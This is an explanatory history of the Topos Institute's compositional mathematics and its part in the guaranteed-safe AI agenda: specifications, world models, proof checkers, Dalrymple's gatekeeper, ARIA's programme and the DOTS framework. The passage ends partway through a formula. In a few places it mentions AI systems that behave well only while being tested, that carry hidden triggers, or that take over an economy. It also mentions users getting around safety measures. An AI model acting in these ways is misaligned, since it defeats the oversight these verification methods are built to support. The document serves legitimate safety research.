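# The Topos Institute and guaranteed-safe AI: compositional mathematics, specification and proof

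## 2021 to 2023: compositional mathematics meets AI safety

The Topos Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its researchers develop applied category theory, a mathematics for building large systems out of smaller ones. Guaranteed-safe AI is a research agenda in AI safety. Its supporters want an AI system's outputs to come with a proof, checkable by computer, that they meet a stated safety requirement within a mathematical model of the world. The agenda got that name in 2024, the same year a British government agency began a programme to fund such work, but the mathematicians and the safety researchers had been talking since at least 2021.

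### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Formal verification means giving a mathematical proof, checkable by a computer, that a system meets a precise requirement. For example, a cash machine has a program that handles withdrawals. The account holds a balance b and the customer asks for an amount a. If a is no larger than b, the machine pays out a and sets the balance to b − a. Otherwise it pays nothing and leaves the balance unchanged.

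The specification is the precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Here it could be that if the balance is zero or more before a request, it is zero or more afterwards. The proof has two cases. When a ≤ b, the new balance is b − a, which is at least zero. When a > b, the balance is still b, which was at least zero. These are the only cases, so the requirement holds for every balance and request, including those a tester would not think to try.

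Anyone who distrusts the proof can run it through a proof checker, a fairly small program that compares each step with the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it did, so it does not matter whether the proof came from an AI system that nobody trusts.

The checker will miss two kinds of problem. First, the specification may be incomplete. A machine that refuses every withdrawal also meets the specification above, so a useful one needs more clauses. Second, the proof assumes that nothing else changes the account between the comparison and the subtraction. Suppose two machines serve one account holding £100, and two people ask for £80 at the same moment. Both machines compare 80 with 100 and approve. The bank pays out £160 even though each program has a valid proof, because the assumption about its surroundings was false.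 A world model is a mathematical description of a system's surroundings, used to predict the effects of the system's actions. A cash machine's world model might fill a page, but one for an AI system running a power grid would have to include the weather, the transmission lines and the customers.

### Topos and the mathematics of joining things

According to the Topos Institute's *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022), its founders incorporated it in November 2019 and opened it on 1 January 2021 with three people. By September 2022 it had ten. Brendan Fong was its chief executive and David Spivak its chief scientist. It had raised over $5 million, about 65% from competitive research grants (largely US federal ones) and the rest from private donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a well-known funder of AI safety. Its stated mission was to shape technology for public benefit through "sciences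 of connection and integration". In practice, much of its early work was modelling software, and its first users were epidemiologists. Fong included "runaway AI" in a list of systems out of balance, alongside the climate, pandemics and misinformation.

The mathematics starts from the definition of a category, which consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to C, there must be a composite arrow from A to C. When three arrows run in a row, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is composed first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves unchanged any arrow it is composed with. The objects might be kinds of data, for example, and the arrows programs that turn one kind into another. Because the definition concerns only how arrows compose, a theorem about categories applies to anything that composes in the same way.

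An open system is a system with an interface through which other systems can connect to it. A water tank with a pipe fitting at the bottom will do as a picture. Let the tank have base area A and water level h, and let q be the rate at which water enters through the fitting. Then A · dh/dt = q, and the tank's own description stops there, because q depends on whatever is on the other side. Now run a pipe between two such tanks. Whatever leaves one enters the other, at a rate proportional to the difference in levels:

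A₁ · dh₁/dt = −k(h₁ − h₂)

A₂ · dh₂/dt = k(h₁ − h₂)

Adding the two equations cancels their right-hand sides, so the total volume A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ never changes. This follows from a fact about each tank (its volume changes only by what passes through the fitting) and a fact about the pipe, without a new study of the joined system. Compositionality is the property that facts about a whole can be worked out from facts about its parts and how they are joined.

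Many properties do not carry over so easily from the parts to the whole. Neither tank overflows on its own, but the short one may spill when it is connected to a tall, full one. The two cash machines failed in the same way. Most of the work is in knowing which properties still hold when systems are connected, and under what conditions.

### The 2021 summit

The summit *Finding the Right Abstractions* ran online on six mornings in May 2021. It grew out of exchanges between Topos and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research intended to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well. Spivak organised it with two safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Long Term Future Fund funded it.

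Topos Institute's summit page, *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), describes category theorists who had tools for making and layering abstractions and were looking for important problems, and safety researchers who felt they lacked good abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation. Topos candidly called this a "hammer and nail situation", which also describes the obvious worry that people with a tool tend to see every problem as suited to it.

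Evan Patterson of Topos gave an introductory talk on categorical logic. Classical logic uses one language for every subject, which makes some subjects needlessly complicated. In categorical logic, a theory is written as a category, and a model of the theory is a structure-preserving map from that category into another. The same theory can describe different kinds of things when it is mapped into different categories, and using a different type of category changes the logic itself. Patterson's examples ranged from algebra to statistical modelling. The approach has obvious appeal for anyone who hopes to write safety requirements about epidemics and electricity grids in one formal system, though the talk did not apply it to an AI system.

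Stuart Armstrong, who came from AI safety, argued that models leave far too much undefined. He tried to account for this with a framework of generalised models, which are the objects of a category, so that one can study how to move from one model to another. The open question was which computations this framework would make easier and which it would make harder.

Two other talks bear more directly on what came later. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, argued that science had concentrated too long on closed systems. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, receives one input and then runs undisturbed, whereas a mobile phone constantly receives and sends signals. Baez regarded intelligences and organisms as open systems, like the phone. Sophie Libkind distinguished two ways of joining systems that change over time. Machines interact when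 the output of one becomes the input of another, while resource sharers interact by altering something they hold in common, as the two cash machines did with the account. Her mathematical framework covered both.

Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, wrote the summit's official record, *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. He kept hearing the same exchange in different conversations. A safety researcher would pose a problem, such as how to keep control of AI, and a category theorist would respond by analysing the concept, asking for example whether a thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the other way round. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but granted that this must be frustrating for people working on an urgent problem. In most of the conversations he heard no explicit attempt to move from analysing concepts to supplying tools.

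He did think he could see what an answer would look like. Russell's paradox arose in set theory because mathematicians had assumed that any description defines a set. They resolved it by dropping that assumption and listing the permitted ways of building new sets from old. Perhaps "truth", "control" and "intelligence" also needed explicit structure in place of a universal assumption. Garrabrant's talk came closest to an example. The standard theory of causation takes its variables as given, but his approach made the division of the world into variables part of the mathematics, and still recovered much of the standard theory. Hirsh judged the summit a success at bringing the two groups together, and suggested a second one, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of them were suitable. In 2021 there were many candidate abstractions, but no one had tried any of them on a safety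 problem.

### The Open Agency Architecture

Before the summit's first session, the organisers had offered participants a recorded conversation between Tallinn and David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as "davidad". In December 2022 Dalrymple published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan that gave the mathematics a specific role. It describes how one might use very powerful AI to end what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which somebody's uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe, without doing more harm than good.

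Dalrymple's central idea was to separate describing the world, choosing a plan and acting, and to let people inspect what passes between them. Most AI developers instead train one large network from end to end, which mixes what the network has learned about the world with its objectives. Eric Drexler, whose ideas inspired the name of Dalrymple's proposal, makes the general case for separation in *The Open Agency Model*. He argues that building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and that there is little to gain from merging the planning, the decisions, the work and the audit into "a single opaque process".

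The first step is to build the world model. AI services called modellers would propose formal descriptions of scientific data, and people would review them much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system would record who had approved each piece and where reviewers had agreed to disagree. Some modellers would be assigned to find events that the current model allows but that would astonish a person, since those are good places to look for mistakes.

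People supply the requirements, and other AI services, called elicitors, would help them express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some would again act as critics, looking for outcomes that meet every requirement written down so far but that people would hate.

Then an AI system uses reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) inside the world model to search for a policy, a rule for acting in each situation. A verified simulator supplies it with ways the current policy might go wrong. Another program works out how well each candidate policy would suit each party and picks a compromise that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. The parties read reports on the proposal and on what would happen without it, then vote on whether to deploy it.

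The deployed policy works at a high level and hands detailed tasks to narrower policies with short time limits. Dalrymple had not settled on how long the top-level policy should run. The post suggests some number of decades, but in a comment elsewhere he describes it running for days, after which human operators decide whether to redeploy it.

What the checker has to establish is a claim about probabilities, and here the plan departs from ordinary statistics. Nobody knows the exact chance of most things that matter. Dalrymple therefore has the world model contain a set K of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, which means that any weighted average of two of its members also belongs to it. A policy π passes if

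P(harm | π) ≤ ε for every P in K,

where ε is the largest risk the parties will accept. Say that experts put this year's chance of a storm surge anywhere from 1% to 3%, and that a proposed barrier fails in one surge out of ten. The guaranteed bound on flooding is then 0.3%, from the worst case in the range. If K contains something close to reality, the bound holds in reality as well. If it does not, the proof is still valid and tells the town nothing.

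AI would also help with the checking, but in a way that limits the harm it can do. In a branch-and-bound algorithm, the computer divides the possible situations into regions and calculates a guaranteed bound for each. It sets aside the regions that the bound shows to be safe and subdivides the rest. An AI system can suggest where to divide them. Bad or malicious suggestions slow the calculation but cannot make it produce a false bound.

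Dalrymple listed four assumptions that all this depends on. He was confident in one, that developers can put time limits on AI agents so that they perform well without locking the world into anything, but the other three are more contentious.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that a world model can be accurate enough for its purpose and still be fully understood by a group of people, as existing science is. Dalrymple thought this far more plausible than reading the hidden knowledge out of an ordinary trained network, though he offered no demonstration.

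The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that there is a set of measurable features of the future such that keeping them all near zero makes human survival very likely. It does not require anyone to formalise all of human values. Dalrymple's main candidates were violations of boundaries such as a person's skin, a cell membrane or a firewall. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes an explanation that a system held to such a rule might protect people from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which arises inside the boundary. A commenter there raised a harder case, in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops, so that everybody starves without any boundary being crossed. The reply was that stopping would break a promise, which is itself a violation. That may be right, but the rule would then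 have to cover promises as well as skins and membranes, and would no longer be simple.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that AI-assisted checkers can prove useful bounds for policies of the necessary complexity, and soon enough to matter. In his forum replies (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*), Dalrymple (davidad) pointed to a competition whose entrants had proved robustness properties of VGG16, an image-recognition network, meaning that small changes to a picture do not change the label. These were proofs about a real network, but they are very far from proving what a policy will do to a country. Dalrymple did not expect existing methods to scale well.

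A reader commenting on the original post summarized the plan as finding a logical statement whose proof would solve a set task, such as putting two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate with no other large effect on the world. He objected that finding such a policy is more or less the task of building and aligning a general AI, and that any system clever enough to find it will also be probing every weakness in the theorem. Dalrymple accepted part of the first objection. He agreed that the planning step uses a powerful AI, but said that specifications and model-checking direct it at the goal. He was content to leave aside the problem of building an AI that humanity could defer to forever, because he saw the plan as a stopgap for which time was short. He also expected that if one of the hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without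 causing a catastrophe. This holds if the proof is never found, but it is harder to see why it should hold if the world model leaves something out.

In another reply, he called the architecture more a research agenda than an engineering one and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time. In March 2024 he added a note to the post, saying that his thesis for the British programme had made the draft "largely outdated".

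### Why the models have to compose

No one is going to write that plan's world model in one piece. A model for managing a pandemic needs specialists in virology, population movement and hospital practice, who do not follow each other's research. If every correction to one part meant rebuilding the rest, reviewers would never finish checking the model.

The day before Dalrymple's post appeared, Cleo Nardo's *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (2022) proposed treating safety methods as components. Each would have a type signature stating what kinds of input and output it has, and researchers would wire compatible ones together. A commenter on Nardo's post supported the idea and recommended doing the wiring in "some kind of double-categorical systems theory, such as David Jaz Myers'". Myers, a mathematician who had also spoken at the 2021 summit, had written a book on the subject. A double category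 has two kinds of arrow, where an ordinary category has one. In a theory of systems, one kind can represent ways of joining systems and the other ways of comparing them, with rules for how the two interact. The commenter thought the theory would also help with world models, because the environment consists mostly of things that have internal state and affect their neighbours.

Another reader was less impressed, arguing that most safety ideas fail in roughly the same hard cases, so combining them gains little. Composition doesn't solve this problem, because an engineer can use it only to work out what follows from properties the parts already have.

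In June 2023 Dalrymple and Owen Lynch, a Topos researcher, proposed a research programme to meet this need in a post on the institute's blog, *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (Davidad and Lynch, 2023). The post lists what a model of a serious problem has to handle, often all at once: several scientific disciplines, interfaces to things outside the model, continuous time and space, chance, uncertainty with no known probabilities, and mixtures of smooth change with sudden jumps. Mathematicians have theories for most of these separately, but they lack a way to combine models of different kinds and know exactly what the combination means.

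They cautioned that a common framework might not solve any equation that physicists cannot already solve. It would, however, define the model exactly, so that any fast approximation, including one produced by machine learning, could be measured against it. In current practice, they said, the model often *is* its software, and 100,000 lines of ill-specified Python give little reason for confidence in an answer. Such a model also lacks the exact definition that a proof about it would need.

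Dalrymple and Lynch took their test of success from Myers. His theory, which he and Libkind later developed into a fuller framework, requires a class of systems to come with definitions of what a system is, what it means to compare two systems, and what it means to compose them. Dalrymple and Lynch conjectured that all three definitions can be given for open systems that drift, diffuse at random and occasionally jump. They also conjectured that the same approach can include the standard mathematics of cause and intervention, which a planner needs to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Their third conjecture, which they called more speculative, was that a single theory can do both. They proved none of the three, and thought the whole programme could take decades. In a reply to a reader, Dalrymple suggested that this problem, compositional world-modelling, was potentially "the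 hard part" of AI safety.

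## 2024: the guaranteed-safe AI paper, the British programme and Topos's part in them

By early 2024 Dalrymple had joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. In February he published the thesis of Safeguarded AI, the agency's new £59 million programme to fund his plan. In May he and sixteen co-authors named the wider agenda "guaranteed-safe AI" and defined it.

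### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought together research plans that several of its seventeen authors had drawn up separately. Some of them had discovered at the Bletchley summit on AI safety how similar their plans were. The authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Topos had no formal part in the paper. None of the authors lists it as an affiliation, and nobody from the institute is thanked in the acknowledgements.

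"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines an AI system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model. A verifier produces the guarantee, which may be a proof or a bound on a probability. The specification should express the risks that a society has agreed to accept. The world model should include every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where the model cannot be exact, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

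Without a world model, a verifier can only relate an AI system's inputs to its outputs. It can prove that a small change to a photograph will not change its label, but not that a robot will not hurt anyone, because the injury would happen after the network has produced its output.

The authors grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
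|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none; the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that keeps trying new inputs to make the system fail | 10: a proven bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

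A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can report how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered, and a level 9 verifier gives a true upper bound on the chance of failure, relative to the model. The highest level of a scale is not always the right goal. For example, a specification that holds in every possible world makes sense for a sorting program but not for a hospital robot. One system can also mix levels, such as by using a stricter model of its own sensors than of the people around it.

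Most AI developers rely on testing instead. Testers question a model or try hard to make it misbehave, and the developer releases it if they find little wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues object that failing to find faults does little to show that a model is safe. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger that is extremely hard to detect for cryptographic reasons.

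Their deeper point is that test results depend on assumptions that may stop holding. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a mishap, one may infer a failure rate below about one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But other drivers may drive more aggressively around the car once they get used to it. An AI system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test. This is a persuasive argument against relying on tests alone, which is all they claim, but the driving example also counts against world models, because a model of last year's drivers goes out of date along with last year's test results. The advantage of a world model is that someone has written the assumption down, so a monitor in the car can check whether it still holds.

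### The gatekeeper

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a way to build such a system, which he called a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is an AI system that works out how another, autonomous AI agent would affect the world and lets the agent act only within limits that people have agreed on.

Developers would build the system by adapting the most capable general AI models. One version would help experts write the world model and the specification, a second would search for proofs, and a third would become the controller, after training that favours networks whose behaviour is easy to verify. People would audit the world model, and a formally verified program would check the proofs. If verification of the main controller failed, a more cautious backup would take over.

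The gatekeeper has to prove an upper bound on a probability. If some condition A holds at time t₀, then

P(harm by t₁ | A at t₀) ≤ p,

where p is the agreed limit. In Dalrymple's example, only injuries that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing count as harm.

A certificate makes such a bound easy to check. One type that Dalrymple lists, the barrier certificate, uses a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of V at the next step is never higher than its present value, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. For example, a tank might be 100 cm deep, with a level that is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 cm each minute and that stays at zero once the tank is empty. If V is the level divided by 100, it reaches 1 at the brim,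 and its expected value never rises because the steps up and down average out. A tank that starts at 5 cm therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever overflowing. Finding a suitable V for a power grid may be very hard, but the checker only has to confirm that V meets these conditions.

Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three strands to answer a common doubt. The tooling strand would build a modelling language, software and a proof checker that experts could use without being mathematicians, in answer to sceptics who say that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning strand would train, in simulation, a controller that had proven bounds and outperformed uncertified rivals, to counter the claim that verifiable AI cannot compete. The applications strand would use such a controller, perhaps to balance an electricity grid or plan clinical trials, to counter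 the claim that nobody would adopt verifiable AI. The tooling would be open to everyone, but the machine-learning work would stay under tight security, because a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for a malicious specification.

After public comment, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning strand. Version 1.1 of the thesis also accepts some methods whose estimates are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computing time. This makes the target easier to reach, but an operator has to stop the computation at some point, when the estimate may still be too low.

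The tooling strand is the part that uses Topos's mathematics. Dalrymple wanted people to build models in a compositional framework and cited David Jaz Myers's book on categorical systems theory for it. An appendix lists open problems, including a theory of open systems that drift, diffuse and jump, which Dalrymple and Owen Lynch had conjectured in 2023. Participants at a workshop that December added the question of whether a safety proof for a whole system can be constructed from safety proofs for its components, and ARIA started the programme without an answer.

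### What Topos researchers did

On 6–8 March 2024 several members of Topos visited Oxford's computer science department for a meeting that Lynch organised with Sam Staton and Paolo Perrone. Myers spoke about his theory of systems, and Staton about a tool for probabilistic programming. LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024), in an online notebook that category theorists share, records the meeting and a retrospective by Lynch.

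One group hoped to bring stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that change continuously under random disturbance, into Myers's theory. After spending an hour trying to remember the necessary analysis, they turned to Markov chains, which move at random from state to state in steps, and found a definition of how these behave over time. Another participant, working alone, wrote out a definition of a double operad, a structure for joining many systems into one while also comparing them. Myers had wanted this definition for years, and the later framework, DOTS, builds on it. Lynch had asked everyone to ground new theory in concrete examples, which he admitted afterwards was "very easy to forget when you are a category theorist".

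Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that wanted to build tools around Dalrymple's programme, paid for the trip. It had formed in October 2023 with two staff and nearly $1 million, none of it from ARIA. It was also working with Topos to define the first problems in using AI for formal verification. Shaowei Lin presented the resulting roadmap on 8 May at a workshop of Topos and Chapman University (Lin, 2024, in *AI-assisted Coding. Correct by Construction, Not by Generation*) and again two weeks later in *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024). The roadmap's thesis was that formal verification is the best available protection for society's systems against attackers, including those who use AI.

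Lin preferred code that is correct by construction to code that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For the cash machine, the usual method is to write the withdrawal program first and then try to prove that the balance never falls below zero. A correct-by-construction method starts from that requirement. Withdrawing an amount a from a balance b leaves b − a, which must be at least zero, so the program may pay out only when a ≤ b. The program includes this check from the start because the proof depends on it.

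Lin (2024) described the finished report in *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, a Topos seminar that September. By Lin's account, verification had been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts of infrastructure, and AI could make it widespread "in years not decades". This aim is more modest and more attainable than building a gatekeeper. For example, verifying a translation from one programming language to another requires a world model that describes only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

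The institute's researchers also went to a workshop in April 2024 on the mathematics of boundaries, the idea that Dalrymple hoped would supply a simple safety specification. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* is one participant's account and reads as a personal view. After a talk on what a good controller must know about the thing it controls, a small group listed every term and symbol the speaker had used and found that each of them had been translating the talk into different mathematics in their heads. They could not usefully argue about "boundary violation" while they still disagreed about what "system" meant.

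The post therefore calls for the organisers of any future workshop to fix the basic terms first, and proposes definitions from Myers's theory. An interface is a type in a double operad, each system has an interface, and an interaction is a way of joining several interfaces into one. The post does not define time, the parts of a system or the set of its possible states. It also does not define a set of states that a system never leaves once inside, a definition most safety proofs would need. At this point the mathematicians were still some way from defining a boundary, and further from proving that an AI system respects one.

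The largest commitment was an award from the programme. Myers leads one of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list at Topos Research UK, the institute's British arm, with Lynch, Sophie Libkind and David Spivak, and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida. The team undertook to develop Myers's systems theory into a framework in which experts, the people affected and computers could together design an auditable model of the surroundings in which an AI system will act. They would also extend the framework to formal verification, devise file formats for storing and exchanging models, and study when a simpler model can safely replace a detailed one that mixes continuous change with discrete steps.

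ARIA wanted all the theory teams to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. The other teams had rival starting points, from programming languages for probability to the theory of learning, so Myers's framework needed their acceptance. Lynch also belonged to Staton's team at Oxford. Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, had a separate award to build a theory of specification languages on the same mathematics.

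### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers the model and not the world. Andrew Dickson argued this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), using the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified software for the landing, which succeeded, but their proof covered only the code. It could not guarantee a safe descent through the atmosphere, or even rule out a faulty transistor in the computer.

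*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* aims for much more than that. One of its examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and refuses any sequence whose risk of harm exceeds a proven bound. The machine's world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. Dickson pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose feedback the paper acknowledges, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the idea called for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

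Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, defended the agenda in the comments on Dickson's post. He argued that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. He also passed on a forecast by several experts that AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and he expected AI to make verified systems quick and cheap to produce. Young later reported in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro's first point partly answers this theoretical objection, since designers can try to keep to the easy cases.

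Another commenter thought that Omohundro had answered the wrong question. A programmer can prove that a program does what it should, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would need a description of every system the program might touch, including faults that nobody has found. The problem is far worse for DNA in a human body than for software, where every bit is knowable in principle.

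Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, published a reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, within a year of the paper. She was not writing on behalf of all seventeen authors. She claimed only that the approach deserves serious investment, and her argument is plainly stronger than the critics' on one point. Dickson had said that advocates of the approach want to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe had already objected that the paper's requirement is a bound on the probability of harm, which need not be zero.

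Ammann's main answer is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is right whether the true figure is 20 or 45. If a model allows everything that can happen in the world, and perhaps more, then a proof of safety in the model also holds in the world. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. Measurements don't have to be perfect either, because the model can start from a range of conditions.

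The logic is correct, but every extra possibility the model allows weakens the guarantee. The earlier storm barrier, which fails in one surge out of ten, had a guaranteed flood risk of at most 0.3% only because experts put the year's chance of a surge no higher than 3%. If they could rule nothing out, the bound would rise to 10%, which is just as valid but much less useful to the town. The problem is most extreme when the model includes people. A designer can assume that lift passengers may press any button at any moment and still prove the lift safe. But if the model allows that any sentence might persuade somebody to do anything, no chatbot can be proved safe. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how one would soundly overapproximate human psychology, and another called the hope of a useful overapproximation "risible". That seems too sweeping, since engineers do this for simple machines,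 but Ammann gives no example for anything like a mind.

The example Ammann does give is a table-tennis robot that learned to play in simulation. The engineers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot played well enough to win matches against people. This shows that a rough abstraction can support good performance, but Ammann acknowledges that this one had no certified limit on its error, which a guarantee would need.

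She also proposes a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and hands over to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. The proof then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the backup could still recover. Shorter horizons allow much more confidence in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proven over n steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε at one in ten thousand, that is about 99.8% for a day and 42% for a year. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience, though, because no proof supplies it. A backup is also useful only while the damage is reversible, so it could help a grid operator who can return to manual control but not a laboratory that has released a virus.

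Two of the defenders' arguments are weaker. The paper argues that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover all of them with a model that people can audit. Ammann also notes that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

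For the programme's applications, Dalrymple asked for problems that scientists already understand in principle, whose outcomes do not depend heavily on small differences in starting conditions, and whose main difficulty is "a lot of moving parts". An electricity grid fits this description much better than mass persuasion or an engineered disease.

Better composition can help with the interacting parts. The effect of a lockdown on electricity demand, for example, would pass through a defined connection between the epidemic model and the grid model. If each piece comes with explicit assumptions about its neighbours, joining the pieces can reveal a clash like that of the two cash machines. This is harder for AI because, as the paper acknowledges, many learned components have no specification of their own. Nobody has written down exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian, so engineers have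 to infer a workable contract for that component before they can use it in a proof.

Composition might also help to connect different levels of description. Two commenters on Dickson's post disagreed about whether physicists can derive the freezing of water from quantum theory using known approximations. One said each step loses accuracy in a way physicists understand. The other replied that the approximations are local, that physicists choose them by looking at real water, and that the gap would be fatal to formal verification. A theory that compares models as well as joining them can record exactly what a simple model leaves out and how large the error may be, but that figure still has to come from proof or experiment.

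Composition cannot reveal an influence that nobody has put in the model, or determine what counts as harm. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses an obstacle at most once in a thousand times. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two rates correctly gives a rate of at most one in a million for both missing it. But if fog can blind both sensors at once and nobody has added fog to the model, the calculation will still give one in a million, when the true rate may be close to one in a thousand.

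## 2025 to spring 2026: composing models and their safety guarantees

When ARIA began its programme, it did not know whether safety proofs for a system's components could be combined into a safety proof for the whole system. Over the next two years, David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and Matteo Capucci worked out a partial answer. They needed a definition of composition broad enough to cover many kinds of model, and then a way to compose guarantees along with the models.

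### Interfaces, interactions, systems and maps

Libkind and Myers (2025) set out the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. They list what anyone has to supply to make some kind of system composable, but they do not define "system" itself. People use the word for differential equations, automata, circuit diagrams and much else, and Libkind and Myers see no reason why everyone should mean the same thing by it.

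One example uses Petri nets, which are diagrams of kinds of things and the events that turn some into others. One small net has a single event, infection, in which a susceptible person and an infected person become two infected people. Another has only recovery, in which an infected person becomes a recovered one.

- An interface is the set of ports through which a system meets its surroundings. The infection net has a port for susceptible people and one for infected people. The recovery net has one for infected people and one for recovered people.
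- An interaction is a rule for connecting interfaces, and it exists separately from the systems. Here it joins the two "infected" ports and gives the whole three ports.
- A system has an interface, and an interaction turns it into a new system. To join the two nets, a modeller places them side by side, as one system with four ports whose halves do not affect each other, and then applies the interaction. The result is the SIR model, a standard model of an epidemic.
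- A map compares one system with another, and includes a matching map between their interfaces. In the SIS model, people who recover can catch the disease again. A map from SIR to SIS sends both susceptible and recovered people to "susceptible", infected people to "infected", and each event to its counterpart.

Interactions and maps have to be different kinds of arrow. With only one kind, an arrow from SIR to SIS could mean either that SIS contains SIR as a part or that SIS is a coarser version of it. A double category has both kinds, along with squares that have interactions on two opposite sides and maps on the other two. A square means that a way of wiring models together is compatible with a way of comparing them. Given such a square, maps between the parts yield a map between the wholes, so a modeller who has compared the parts does not have to compare the wholes from scratch.

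Much of the earlier work on categories of systems dealt only with joining systems together. John Baez and colleagues added maps between systems, but only when the interfaces were identical. This rules out the map from SIR to SIS, which takes three ports to two. Courser's thesis removed that restriction but required every interface to divide into inputs and outputs, and a port for infected people is neither an input nor an output.

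Maps matter for safety because much of what an engineer wants to know about a system is a map. Libkind and Myers show this with Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set of states, a rule that updates the state when an input arrives, and a readout that depends only on the state. One example is a clock whose states are the whole numbers and which moves from each number to the next. A map from the clock to another machine assigns that machine a state at every tick, consistent with its update rule, so the map is a possible history of that machine.

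In their example, one counter feeds another, and each counts 0, 1, 0, 1. Given a steady input of 1s, the pair counts from 0 to 3 in binary. If the interface hides the twos digit, two different histories produce the same output, so an inspector who sees only the output cannot tell them apart.

DOTS consists mostly of definitions, with recipes for producing whole theories of systems. The recipes cover systems that join by gluing parts together, sharing variables, or feeding outputs into inputs, including ordinary differential equations and many decision problems with random outcomes. The paper does not list a construction for open systems that drift, diffuse and jump, for which Dalrymple and Lynch wanted such a theory in 2023. Libkind and Myers also warn that one cannot always work out everything a composite system does from what its parts do, though one can often work out some of it.

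### Assumptions and guarantees

Myers's *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory* divides the subject into designing systems, analysing their behaviour, and specifying good behaviour and checking for it. To check behaviour, Myers turned to assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985. A component is seldom safe in every environment, so its designer states the assumptions made about the environment and what the component guarantees when those assumptions hold.

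Two weeks before the DOTS paper came out, Myers (2025) gave a talk, *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, that described how to treat such certified components in the same algebra. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gave the full account.

For a Moore machine, let s be the state, i the input, u the update rule and v the readout. The engineer chooses a condition φ that marks the safe states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, and proves that

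φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

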